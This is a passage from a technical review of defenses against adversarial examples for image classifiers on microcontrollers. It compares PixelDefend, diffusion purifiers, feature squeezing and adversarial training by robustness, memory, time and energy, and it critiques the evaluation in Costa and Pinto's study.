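GeoDA's result is also hard to explain. Larger changes are harder to undo, and GeoDA's averaged 9.6 brightness levels per value on the int-8 network, compared with 3.5 on the full-precision one. But they averaged 7.9 levels on the int-16 network, where PixelDefend still restored accuracy to 79.0%, so the modest increase in distortion is unlikely to have caused a 41-point drop. The int-8 examples could also be repaired, since feature squeezing restored accuracy to 75.0% on the same images.

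### Why one dataset, and why squeezing did better

Costa and Pinto tested PixelDefend only on CIFAR-10 because their hardware could not handle larger images. PixelCNN produces 256 probabilities for every colour value, or about 0.8 million numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.1 million for a person-detection image. The number of steps grows in the same proportion. If the time per value were the same as in the original experiments, one person-detection image would take about 2.5 seconds on the desktop graphics card. Their PixelCNN has more than two million parameters, which they consider too many for a microcontroller with a few megabytes of memory.

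On the int-8 network, PixelDefend beat feature squeezing only under DeepFool and the L-infinity version of Square, by at most about 2 points. Costa and Pinto do not give a reason, but perturbations may survive PixelDefend at edges and in fine textures, where PixelCNN's prediction is far from the actual value. AutoAttack changes nearly every value in the image, including those at edges and in textures. A median filter does not depend on such a prediction.

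The settings may also have contributed, because Costa and Pinto chose the limit ε using the same very weak PGD attack they used to tune feature squeezing.

The ranking may not hold in general, because the original experiments produced the opposite one. Under iterated FGSM with a limit of 2 levels, accuracy was 71% with PixelDefend and 13% with feature squeezing. The two studies used different classifiers and attacks, so neither shows which defense removes more perturbations when the attacker doesn't account for either.

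### Attacking through the purifier

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker does not need the purifier's true gradient. Their technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defense in the forward pass but replaces the hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

A purifier g should return an image close to the one it received, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest approximation is therefore to treat its derivative as 1, exactly as the straight-through estimator does for rounding. If f is the classifier's loss, the approximate gradient is:

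gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the purified image g(x)

The attack then works as follows:

1. Purify the current attacked image with PixelDefend.
2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels.
3. Move the unpurified image a small step in that direction, and pull it back if it exceeds the perturbation limit.
4. Repeat, using the real purifier each time.

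If raising a purified pixel would increase the loss, the attacker raises the corresponding input pixel and runs PixelDefend again to check the effect. The direction is sometimes wrong, so the attack needs more iterations than one with exact gradients, but the errors tend to average out. The attack must use the real purifier in the forward pass. When the researchers used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, because it no longer accounted for what the purifier removed.

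With a limit of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels, BPDA reduced the accuracy of a network behind PixelDefend to 9%. The network had 95% accuracy on clean images. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46% accuracy under attack at the same limit. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of PixelCNN because a trained model was available, so the system they broke was not identical to the original.

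In a later evaluation, adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. The original PixelDefend paper reported large gains, but its attacks did not take the purifier into account.

The 9% is not directly comparable with Costa and Pinto's 55.2%, because their AutoAttack examples were limited to about one level and were not crafted against the purifier. A BPDA attack at one level might leave more than 9%, but their test cannot show how much of the 55.2% would remain. An attacker could use the same approximation for both the purifier and the int-8 network's rounding.

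### When the generative model itself produces adversarial examples

Even a perfect purifier could fail if some of the images it accepts as ordinary are adversarial. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated this with Defense-GAN, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then passes G(z) to the classifier.

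The researchers found images of handwritten digits that the generator could produce exactly and the classifier got wrong, even though they looked almost the same as real test images. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, so its accuracy under attack would be 0%. The actual version's search is imperfect, so it often returns a slightly different image, which happened to disrupt the attack. A second attack using BPDA succeeded on 45% of images.

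Purification has a general limitation because a generative model learns which images are plausible but not where a particular classifier makes mistakes. A better generative model removes more unnatural perturbations, but it may still leave plausible images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier and called the method DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked image:

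noisy image = √α × attacked image + √(1 − α) × random noise

Then it runs the diffusion model's denoising steps from that noise level back to zero. With α = 0.96, the noising step multiplies the image's pixel values by 0.98 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A perturbation of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.029, much less than the noise, so the model is likely to remove it along with the noise.

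Choosing the amount of noise involves the same trade-off as choosing the limit in PixelDefend. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the information that identifies the object.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first proves that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This concerns whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image gets the right label. The second gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified and clean images:

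distance ≤ size of the perturbation + two terms that grow with the amount of noise

This limit is lowest when DiffPure adds no noise and returns the attacked image unchanged. The theorem therefore describes the damage that noise can do, but it doesn't prove that purification brings an image closer to the clean one.

DiffPure outperformed the best adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its advantage reached 36 points against types of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not encountered. Purification is attractive mainly because the diffusion model is trained on clean images and so is not specialized to any attack, whereas adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training.

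These scores depend on how well the attack computes gradients through the purifier. Storing every denoising step takes memory proportional to the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and uses constant memory. The added noise also makes the gradient differ from run to run, but an attacker can average it over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

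*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that earlier general-purpose adaptive attacks were ineffective against diffusion purifiers because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. It introduced an attack designed for these problems, which succeeded against the purifiers. Athalye and colleagues had already identified randomness and long chains of computation as two common causes of misleading robustness scores, and DiffPure has both. The early robustness figures for diffusion purifiers are therefore probably too high.

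### One-step purifiers and purifiers for phones

*LightPure* (2024) addresses purification for autonomous mobile systems. A diffusion purifier takes hundreds of milliseconds per image on a standard mobile device, while LightPure adds noise in one step and recovers the image in another. The paper argues that purification suits such systems because retraining the classifier may take too long, or may be impossible if it is proprietary.

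Other researchers shorten the process with consistency models. A consistency model learns to map every noisy image on a denoising path directly to the clean image at its end, skipping the steps in between. Developers can train one from scratch or distil it from an existing diffusion model. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes that such models can generate an image in two to four network evaluations.

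Using fewer generation steps does not always make the whole defense fast. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) uses a model that generates an image in one step, but the defense repeats that step while searching for the internal code of a suitable clean image.

*DBLP* (2025) trains a one-step purifier for attacked images. Ordinary diffusion training adds noise to a clean image, whereas DBLP adds noise to an adversarially perturbed image and trains the model to return the clean one, so that the output does not depend on the perturbation. This fits the task more closely, but the developer has to choose which perturbations to train on, which gives up some of the independence from attacks that made purification attractive.

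Making a purifier faster can make it easier to attack. With a single pass through a smooth network, the attacker avoids the vanishing gradients and high memory use caused by a long chain of steps. If the purifier is deterministic, the attacker also doesn't need to average over random noise. High scores for a one-step purifier are therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester computes gradients through the purifier and classifier together.

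### Small denoising networks

A much simpler option is a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a corrupted image and learns to reproduce the clean one. For a denoiser g, training minimises:

average of ‖g(clean image + noise) − clean image‖²

Song, Nowozin and colleagues suggested developing this kind of method into a purification network, which would learn to produce the cleaned image directly instead of searching for each value. Such a network could be very small. One with three convolutional layers of 3×3 filters, going from 3 colour channels to 16, 16 and back to 3, has only 3,203 parameters, compared with more than two million in Costa and Pinto's PixelCNN. It is unclear whether so small a network could remove adversarial perturbations. Training on random noise does not prepare it for perturbations chosen to fool the classifier, and training on adversarial examples specializes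 it to the attacks that produced them.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* compares PixelDefend to MagNet, an earlier defense that uses one component to detect attacks and another to clean the image. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet in 2017. Athalye and colleagues cite that attack as evidence that when a purifier is smooth, ordinary gradients through the purifier and classifier are often enough to break the defense. A small autoencoder is smooth, so an attacker would not need BPDA.

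Converting the purifier to int-8 would bring back the staircase-shaped output, but the straight-through estimator can get around that. The conversion could also make the purifier less accurate. PixelDefend compares 256 probabilities, which average 0.4% each, and an int-8 probability has steps of about 0.4 percentage points. Many neighbouring brightness levels would round to the same probability, so the purifier could no longer identify the most likely one. Comparing the scores before the softmax might reduce ties. A denoising autoencoder avoids this problem because it outputs pixel values directly, with a final rounding error of at most half a brightness level if its output step is 1/255.

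## What each defense costs in memory, time and energy

Training-based defenses add nothing to the memory, time or energy that a device needs to classify an image. On the board that Costa and Pinto used, median smoothing would add less than 1% to the time needed to classify a CIFAR-10 image. A detector that checks one squeezed copy of the image would double that time, and PixelDefend would take at least a minute. These last three figures are estimates from operation counts, because Costa and Pinto published no running times or energy measurements for any defense.

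### The budget of a real board

Costa and Pinto ran their experiments on two identical NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q boards. According to STMicroelectronics' product page *STM32L552ZE*, the chip has a Cortex-M33 core running at 110 MHz, 512 KB of flash, 256 KB of SRAM, a full set of DSP instructions and a floating-point unit. The much faster NUCLEO-H743ZI2, one of three boards that Huckelberry and colleagues used, has a Cortex-M7 core running at up to 480 MHz, 2 MB of flash and about 1 MB of SRAM.

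A neural network's work is usually measured in multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The table shows what the two image networks in the MLPerf Tiny benchmark need. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) gives the file sizes, and *EdgeMark* gives the parameter and operation counts. The last two rows are measurements of TensorFlow Lite Micro from Plumerai's *MLPerf Tiny 1.0 confirms* (2022).

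| | CIFAR-10 classifier | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | 96 KB | 325 KB |
| Parameters | 78,666 | 221,794 |
| Multiply-accumulates per image | 12.6 million | 7.6 million |
| Working memory | 54 KB | 99 KB |
| Time per image, Cortex-M4 at 120 MHz | 376 ms | 336 ms |

Plumerai sells a competing inference engine, so it has an interest in making TensorFlow Lite Micro look slow. But another company, OctoML, reported similar times in its official benchmark results, using Arm's optimised routines on the same type of core: 390 ms for CIFAR-10 and 301 ms for person detection.

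The CIFAR-10 classifier takes about 3.6 clock cycles per multiply-accumulate and the person detector about 5.3. The difference probably comes from the person detector's depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. *Measuring what Really Matters* (2021) found that these layers take longer per operation than any other type it tested.

The Cortex-M33 has similar arithmetic instructions to the Cortex-M4, so scaling by clock speed gives a reasonable estimate of about 410 ms per CIFAR-10 image and 367 ms per person-detection image on Costa and Pinto's board. The Zephyr Project's *Nucleo L552ZE Q* page lists a current of 62 microamperes per megahertz. At 110 MHz and 3 volts, the power is about 20 milliwatts, which gives roughly 8.4 millijoules (mJ) per CIFAR-10 image and 7.5 mJ per person-detection image. A network may draw somewhat more, since makers usually measure such figures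 with simple test programs.

When a defense adds running time, it also adds energy use. *Measuring what Really Matters* found that energy rises almost linearly with time for whole networks (a correlation of 0.995), with a different slope for each microcontroller.

Flash memory may be a tighter limit than time. Plumerai measured 210 KB of program code for the person detector under TensorFlow Lite Micro. This apparently excludes the weights, because the equivalent figure for the benchmark's anomaly detector is only 67 KB, while that model alone takes 270 KB. The person detector's code and model file together would slightly exceed the 512 KB of flash on Costa and Pinto's board, so a developer might have to trim the software before adding any defense.

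### What the standard benchmark leaves out

The MLPerf Tiny benchmark cannot supply the missing measurements under its original rules. Banbury and colleagues excluded pre-processing from the timed period, so adding a median filter would not change a network's latency score. The stricter of the benchmark's two divisions also forbids retraining, so a company could submit an adversarially trained network only to the open division.

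Version 1.3, the latest round listed on MLCommons' *MLPerf Tiny* page, came out in September 2025. It contains 70 results from four submitters, and 27 of the results include power measurements (MLCommons, 2025). A new test in this round covers wake words in a continuous audio stream and includes feature extraction, but the round has no equivalent test for images.

*Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) criticises the benchmark for measuring energy and latency over a few repetitions while computing accuracy on a whole set of inputs. This makes little difference for an undefended network, which takes about the same time on every image. But if a defense does extra work only on suspicious images, its average time and energy depend on how often it does that work, and a few repetitions could misrepresent them.

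### The offline cost of training

Ordinary training computes the gradient once per batch. K-step PGD training computes it K + 1 times, K times to craft the adversarial examples and once to update the weights. Costa and Pinto use ten steps and train for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), so each image requires 11 gradient computations per epoch and 550 in total.

The slowdown can be smaller than a factor of 11. A training step consists of three computations of roughly equal size: running the network forward, carrying the gradient back through the layers, and computing the gradient for the weights. Each step of crafting an adversarial example needs only the first two. Ten crafting steps and one update therefore take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 computations instead of 3, or about 7.7 times as much work.

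Training the CIFAR-10 classifier on its 50,000 images takes about 720 trillion multiply-accumulates in total. A graphics card that sustained a trillion per second would finish in 12 minutes, although such small networks rarely use a graphics card's full capacity. The microcontroller would need about nine months, even if it could compute gradients as fast as it runs int-8 layers.

The other training-based defenses compare with this as follows:

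- **Ensemble training** can reuse its adversarial examples. Crafting one PGD and one FGSM version of each image takes 11 gradient computations per source network, compared with 500 for crafting new examples in every epoch.
- **Sinkhorn training** adds up to 50 iterations per batch to compute the distance between clean and attacked representations. For a batch of 128 images this takes about 5 million operations, less than running the CIFAR-10 classifier once. It also has to run the network on the clean images.
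- **Defensive distillation** crafts no examples, but it trains two networks. Costa and Pinto used 200 epochs for CIFAR-10, 50 for person detection and 25 for coffee diseases. If the teacher needs as many epochs as the student, that is 400, 100 and 50 gradient computations per image.

Measured adversarial training times exist only for larger networks. Thorsteinsson and colleagues took two hours on one graphics card to train a ResNet-18, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier. A developer trains each version of the network only once, however many devices receive it, so training time is unlikely to determine which defense to use.

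Adversarial training can indirectly increase memory use and inference time on the device if the developer enlarges the network to recover lost accuracy. Doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples the weights and the multiply-accumulates, since both depend on input channels times output channels. The CIFAR-10 classifier would grow to about 315 KB of weights and 50 million multiply-accumulates. It would still fit on Costa and Pinto's board, but each image would take about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4.

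### Colour-depth reduction and median smoothing

Costa and Pinto note that colour-depth reduction can be a simple shift operation. Shifting a value right by four bits keeps its top four bits but always rounds down, whereas the formula from Xu and colleagues rounds to the nearest level. A 256-byte table that stores the rounded result for each brightness level gives that formula's exact output with one memory read per value.

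Median smoothing takes more computation. A program can find the median of nine values with a fixed sequence of 19 compare-and-swap operations, each of which puts two values in order. The next table gives the total for a 3×3 window on the three image sizes, counting each colour value separately. The times assume a 110 MHz clock and about 20 cycles per value with DSP instructions or 120 without.

| Image | Colour values | Compare-and-swaps | Time with DSP | Time without DSP | Three image rows |
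|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 58,368 | 0.6 ms | 3 ms | 288 bytes |
| 96×96 (person detection) | 27,648 | 525,312 | 5 ms | 30 ms | 864 bytes |
| 224×224 (coffee diseases) | 150,528 | 2,860,032 | 27 ms | 164 ms | 2,016 bytes |

The compare-and-swaps amount to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's multiply-accumulates and 7% of the person detector's. These percentages are only a rough guide because the two operations run at different speeds. Smoothing adds an estimated 0.1% to the running time for CIFAR-10 and 1.4% for person detection with DSP instructions.

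DSP instructions help because a 32-bit register can hold four 8-bit brightness values. One instruction subtracts four pairs of values at once and records which value in each pair is larger. A second instruction picks the four smaller values, and a third picks the four larger ones. These three instructions do four compare-and-swaps, while a core without DSP instructions needs about five instructions for each.

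The filter needs very little memory because it can overwrite the image row by row, keeping only the original values of the few rows that the window still covers. The last column of the table gives the size of three rows. Writing the result to a second full image would take 3 KB for CIFAR-10, 27 KB for person detection and 147 KB, more than half of the board's SRAM, for coffee diseases.

The 2×2 window that Costa and Pinto used for CIFAR-10 and coffee diseases takes at most five compare-and-swaps per value, so it needs about a quarter of the computation of a 3×3 window. For their 6×6 person-detection window, it is probably easier to keep a running count of each brightness level. When the window moves one pixel, the program removes the six values that leave, adds the six that enter and adjusts the median. At about 100 cycles per value, this takes 25 ms for a person-detection image, or 7% of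 the classification time. DSP instructions hardly help with this method.

Costa and Pinto conclude that Cortex-M microcontrollers can handle feature squeezing only if they have a compatible DSP or floating-point unit. That condition seems too strict. A 3×3 median filter running without DSP instructions would add only about 1% to the classification time for CIFAR-10 and 8% for person detection, even if the network ran as fast as it does on a chip with those instructions. Without them, the network would also run more slowly, so the filter's share would be even smaller. A floating-point unit wouldn't speed up this filter, which only compares integers.

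### Running the network again to detect attacks

Xu and colleagues' detector runs the whole network again for each squeezed copy of the input. On Costa and Pinto's board, one copy raises the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 0.41 to 0.82 seconds, and three copies raise it to 1.64 seconds.

The filters can also require a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 detector's third squeezer averages similar patches across the image. If it compares the 3×3 patch around each pixel with those at 169 nearby positions, it needs about 4.7 million operations, more than a third as many as the network itself needs.

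The runs share the same weights, so flash use hardly changes. But the program must keep its own copy of the original image, because TensorFlow Lite Micro may reuse the input's memory for later layers. That copy takes 3 KB for a CIFAR-10 image and 147 KB for a coffee image.

A faster inference engine can offset the time added by the second run. Plumerai reports 170 ms for the CIFAR-10 classifier on the 120 MHz Cortex-M4, so two runs take 341 ms, less than the 376 ms for one run in TensorFlow Lite Micro. Plumerai's official benchmark result of 173 ms on a similar chip supports the reported speed. For person detection, two runs take 389 ms with Plumerai's engine, slightly more than one run in TensorFlow Lite Micro.

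A developer could also run the check only when the first result would trigger an action, such as unlocking a door. On a camera that rarely sees people, checking only the images labelled "person" would add almost no computing time or energy on average. But this would miss an attack that hides a person, because the image would not be labelled "person" and so would not be checked.

### Why PixelDefend takes a minute or much longer

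PixelDefend's generative model, PixelCNN, has more than two million parameters, which would take at least 8 MB in float-32 and about 2 MB in int-8. Two megabytes is four times the flash on Costa and Pinto's board and all of the flash on the NUCLEO-H743ZI2. A chip with 4 MB of flash could store the int-8 parameters, so time is the harder limit.

PixelCNN applies most of its weights once at every pixel. With about 2 million weights and 1,024 pixels, a full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes up to about 2 billion multiply-accumulates, 163 times as many as the classifier needs. If each operation took as long as it does in the classifier, one pass would take 67 seconds on Costa and Pinto's board and 15 seconds at 480 MHz.

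PixelDefend changes the image one pixel at a time, and each change affects the predictions for later pixels, so the simplest program reruns the whole network for every pixel. With 1,024 passes, one image would take 19 hours, or three times as long with a separate pass for each colour value.

A more efficient program stores intermediate results and computes only what is new at each pixel. This reduces the total to about one full pass but uses extra SRAM. Purifying the image would still take more than 160 times as long as classifying it. The time grows with the number of pixels, so a person-detection image would take about ten minutes.

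### Diffusion purifiers and small denoisers

Diffusion purifiers are larger still. A widely used diffusion model for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters and needs about 6 billion multiply-accumulates per denoising step. In int-8, its weights would need 70 times the flash available on Costa and Pinto's board. Even if the board could read them from an external memory chip at full speed, one step would take more than three minutes and 100 steps more than five hours. A one-step purifier would still take more than three minutes unless its network were also much smaller.

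The denoiser with three convolutional layers and 3,203 parameters needs only 3 KB of flash, but its cost depends strongly on the image size:

| Image | Multiply-accumulates | Compared with the classifier | Time | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3.2 million | 0.26 times | 0.1 s | 32 KB |
| 96×96 | 29 million | 3.8 times | 1 s | 288 KB |

For person detection, this tiny denoiser would take longer to run than the detector it protects. The detector shrinks the image in its first layers, so it does most of its computation at low resolution, whereas the denoiser has to work at full resolution in every layer.

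The denoiser's 16 channels at full resolution also take up 144 KB. The middle layer must keep its input and output in memory at the same time, which takes 288 KB, more than the 256 KB of SRAM on Costa and Pinto's board. Processing the image in narrow strips would save memory, but TensorFlow Lite Micro runs each layer on the whole image. Running the denoiser at half resolution would cut time and memory to a quarter but lose fine detail.

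### Energy per CIFAR-10 image

The table converts the estimated times for Costa and Pinto's board into energy at a power draw of 20 milliwatts. An undefended classification takes 0.41 seconds and uses 8.4 millijoules.

| Defense | Extra flash | Extra time | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-based | none | none | none |
| 4-bit colour depth and 3×3 median | a few KB of code | 0.6 ms | 0.01 mJ |
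| Small denoiser | 3 KB plus code | 0.1 s | 2 mJ |
| Detector with one squeezed copy | a few KB of code | 0.4 s | 8 mJ |
| Detector with three squeezed copies | a few KB of code | at least 1.2 s | at least 25 mJ |
| PixelDefend, storing intermediate results | 2 MB | 67 s | 1,400 mJ |
| PixelDefend, one full pass per pixel | 2 MB | 19 hours | 1.4 million mJ |
| One diffusion step | 36 MB | 3.3 minutes | 4,000 mJ |

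A typical coin cell holds about 2.4 million mJ. If it powered only the processor, it would last for roughly 290,000 undefended classifications, or about half as many with a detector that uses one squeezed copy of each image. With the better version of PixelDefend, it would last for about 1,800 classifications. The simplest version would use more than half of the cell's energy on a single image.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they ignore memory delays and differences between compilers. Errors of that size would not eliminate the large differences between the defenses, but the small difference between the denoiser and the detector with one copy is less certain.

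### Microcontrollers with neural accelerators

Some newer chips have a neural accelerator, a circuit that performs many multiply-accumulates at once. Syntiant reports that, on MLPerf Tiny, its Core 2 accelerator runs the CIFAR-10 classifier in 5.1 ms using 0.14 mJ, and the person detector in 4.1 ms using 0.10 mJ. That is 70 to 80 times as fast as TensorFlow Lite Micro on the Cortex-M4. An adversarial-example detector that runs the CIFAR-10 classifier on the input and three squeezed copies would need about 20 ms and 0.6 mJ, far less than a single run on Costa and Pinto's board.

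Smoothing takes less time than detection on an ordinary core, but more on a chip with an accelerator. The accelerator speeds up neural network layers, while a median filter would usually still have to run on the ordinary core. For person detection, a 3×3 median takes about 5 ms on a core like the Cortex-M33, more than the 4.1 ms that Core 2 needs for the whole network. The 6×6 median that Costa and Pinto used would take about six times as long as the network. An averaging filter could replace the median and run on the accelerator, because it is a convolution, but averaging spreads out a large change to one pixel instead of removing it.

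Newer processor cores can ease this bottleneck. STMicroelectronics recommends its STM32N6 microcontroller for complex AI tasks (*Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results*, 2025), and the chip's Cortex-M55 core can compare 16 brightness values with one instruction. The chip has 4.2 MB of SRAM and an accelerator that the company rates at a peak of 600 billion operations per second. It also has an image signal processor, which cleans up the camera's signal before the image reaches the network. If a chip's image processor includes a suitable noise filter, smoothing would take no time on the core. In the attack that Huckelberry and colleagues describe, the attacker feeds altered data into the chip's camera connection, so the filter would smooth that data too.

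Small denoisers also become practical on commercial accelerator chips. *Toward Attention-based TinyML* (2024) lists the Alif E3 at 2 to 45 billion operations per second and the GAP9 at 10 to 60 billion when running small networks. The small denoiser needs 58 million operations for a person-detection image, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. At the Alif E3's rates, that takes 1 to 29 ms, compared with about a second on Costa and Pinto's board.

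PixelDefend would gain less from the GAP9's faster arithmetic because it has to finish one pixel before it starts the next. An accelerator is fast partly because it loads a weight once and uses it for many pixels. PixelDefend would have to read about 2 MB of weights 1,024 times, or 2 GB per image. With a memory that delivers 1 GB per second, reading the weights would take two seconds, while the arithmetic of one full PixelCNN pass would take only 0.07 to 0.4 seconds at the GAP9's rates.

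A diffusion model avoids this problem because each step processes all pixels together. At the GAP9's rates, one step of the CIFAR-10 model would take between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds, if the chip could fetch the 36 MB of weights from external memory quickly enough.

*Toward Attention-based TinyML* simulated a chip that runs DINOv2-Small, an image model with about 22 million parameters, 4.8 times per second at 7.3 mJ per image. Without its accelerator, the same design processed one image every 17 seconds. These figures come from a detailed circuit simulation rather than a finished chip, but they suggest that a one-step purifier of similar size could eventually run on a device of this class.

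Any purifier on a microcontroller would probably have to be quantized as well, because most accelerators for small devices support only quantized networks (Huckelberry et al.).

Ordinary microcontrollers are improving too. MLPerf Tiny's reference results were measured on the STM32L4 family. STMicroelectronics reports that its STM32U3 series uses just over a sixth as much energy and runs the benchmark's keyword-spotting network more than 48 times per second. On a U3, a detector with one squeezed copy would use about a third of the energy of an undefended network on an L4. The company also gives a power draw of 245 milliwatts, but this is probably a misprint, since it is twelve times the estimate for Costa and Pinto's board.

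## Comparing the two families under equal conditions

Costa and Pinto conclude that pre-processing defenses work better against small perturbations, while training-based defenses suit microcontrollers better because they add no computation at inference. The conclusion about computation holds, but the one about small perturbations comes mostly from unequal tests. The training-based defenses were tested against new attacks aimed at the defended networks, often with much larger changes to the image, while the pre-processing defenses were tested against old examples made for undefended networks.

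### The int-8 results side by side

The table gives the adversarial accuracies (%) of the int-8 networks. It leaves out ensemble training, which gave almost no protection, and the person detector, whose scores with squeezing are doubtful.

| Task and defense | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | DeepFool | Square (L2) | Square (L-infinity) | Boundary | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
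| CIFAR-10, none | 9.8 | 5.6 | 78.4 | 67.8 | 82.3 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 73.2 | 18.0 | 43.4 | 54.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Sinkhorn training | 72.3 | 19.0 | 45.8 | 47.5 | 73.6 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 65.7 | 5.0 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, feature squeezing | 70.6 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PixelDefend | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83.2 | 71.7 | 81.2 | 74.0 | 37.5 |
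| Coffee, none | 9.5 | 3.3 | 40.6 | 65.2 | 78.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Coffee, PGD training | 76.9 | 29.5 | 25.9 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Coffee, Sinkhorn training | 75.5 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 64.8 | 93.6 | 3.0 | 86.8 |
| Coffee, distillation | 91.8 | 5.0 | 49.4 | 77.5 | 95.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Coffee, feature squeezing | 14.4 | 15.2 | 63.5 | 68.8 | 82.4 | 75.5 | 50.0 |

Feature squeezing scores higher than PGD training under six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and four of the seven on coffee. Taken at face value, these results make it the stronger defense.

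### Old examples against new ones

Costa and Pinto reused the old adversarial examples for feature squeezing and PixelDefend because pre-processing is known to mask gradients, which could make a new attack fail and the defenses seem more secure than they are.

An attack on a model with an input filter can fail because the gradient through the filter is missing, which can make the defense look stronger than it is. Reusing adversarial examples made without the filter doesn't avoid this problem. Those examples weren't designed to survive the filter, so a high score against them may only mean that the attacker didn't know about it. The usual solution is an adaptive attack, which approximates the missing gradient.

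Three of the attacks in the study don't need that approximation. Costa and Pinto included Square, Boundary and GeoDA because they were designed to overcome masked gradients, and ran them directly on undefended int-8 networks, which also mask gradients. They could have attacked the squeezed networks the same way, by submitting each trial image to the filter and network together. Attacking PixelDefend this way would have been slow but possible. At the 3.6 images per second of the original experiments, 1,000 trial images for each test image would take almost five minutes, or about 15 hours for 200 test images.

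Some of the old examples did not fool even a network with no defense. The undefended int-8 CIFAR-10 network kept 82.3% accuracy against the L-infinity version of Square, about 5 points below its clean accuracy. The squeezed network's 80.4% on the same images is therefore nearly a second measurement of its clean accuracy (83.0%).

Other studies suggest that the choice of adversarial examples strongly affects measured accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested a PGD-trained network that kept 44% accuracy under a direct PGD attack but 83% on examples transferred from a separately trained network. With perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 46% in its original tests to 9% under an adaptive attack. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between the two families in the table.

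### How large the perturbations were

Both families were tested with the same attack settings, but the resulting perturbations differed. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Boundary and GeoDA search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, so they generally produce larger ones against a more robust network. The next table compares the average L2 distortion of the examples given to the squeezed and the PGD-trained int-8 networks.

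| Attack | CIFAR-10, squeezed | CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | Coffee, squeezed | Coffee, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1.73 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 0.26 | 0.66 | 2.42 | 4.61 |
| Square (L2) | 0.75 | 2.23 | 3.11 | 5.53 |
| Boundary | 1.38 | 3.42 | 25.56 | 49.39 |
| GeoDA | 2.08 | 5.12 | 31.51 | 45.65 |

The attacks on the PGD-trained networks produced distortions 1.4 to 5 times as large. The claim that training-based defenses are less robust to small perturbations rests largely on these attacks, even though the perturbations were not small for the trained networks.

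Both families face the same perturbation limit under AutoAttack and the L-infinity version of Square. PGD training scores higher in three of these four comparisons and 1.4 points lower in the fourth, even though the attacks it faced were aimed at it. These comparisons therefore give no reason to prefer pre-processing against small perturbations.

Even the equal limits were low. The appendix lists an AutoAttack limit of 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and person detection and 0.009 for coffee, while the common choice is 8/255 (about 0.031). The last column of this table gives the L2 distortion of an attack that changes every value by 8/255.

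| Task | AutoAttack limit | Limit in brightness levels | Average L2 on the undefended network | L2 of a full 8/255 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| Person detection | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 5.22 |
| Coffee diseases | 0.009 | 2.3 | 2.87 | 12.17 |

The limits are low because a change of one or two brightness levels was enough to push the accuracy of the undefended full-precision networks below random guessing. Such low limits are reasonable for showing how fragile an undefended network is, but they are a mild test of a defense, because an attacker who can feed digital images into a device has no reason to stop at one level when a change of eight is still hard to see.

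Nobody has tested these defended networks at 8/255, and both families could do badly. PGD training used changes of up to 0.008, about a quarter of that limit. Feature squeezing kept only 13% accuracy under iterated FGSM at two levels in the PixelDefend experiments.

Costa and Pinto mention two other ways to configure the attacks. They could have stopped every attack at a fixed distortion, or continued until accuracy reached 0% on every network and then compared the distortions. They rejected both because of the extra engineering work, saying that a fixed limit would mean controlling four distortion measures instead of one accuracy. But each attack needs a limit only on the measure it minimises, and either method would have made the scores of the two families much easier to compare.

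### Counting successes or taking the worst attack

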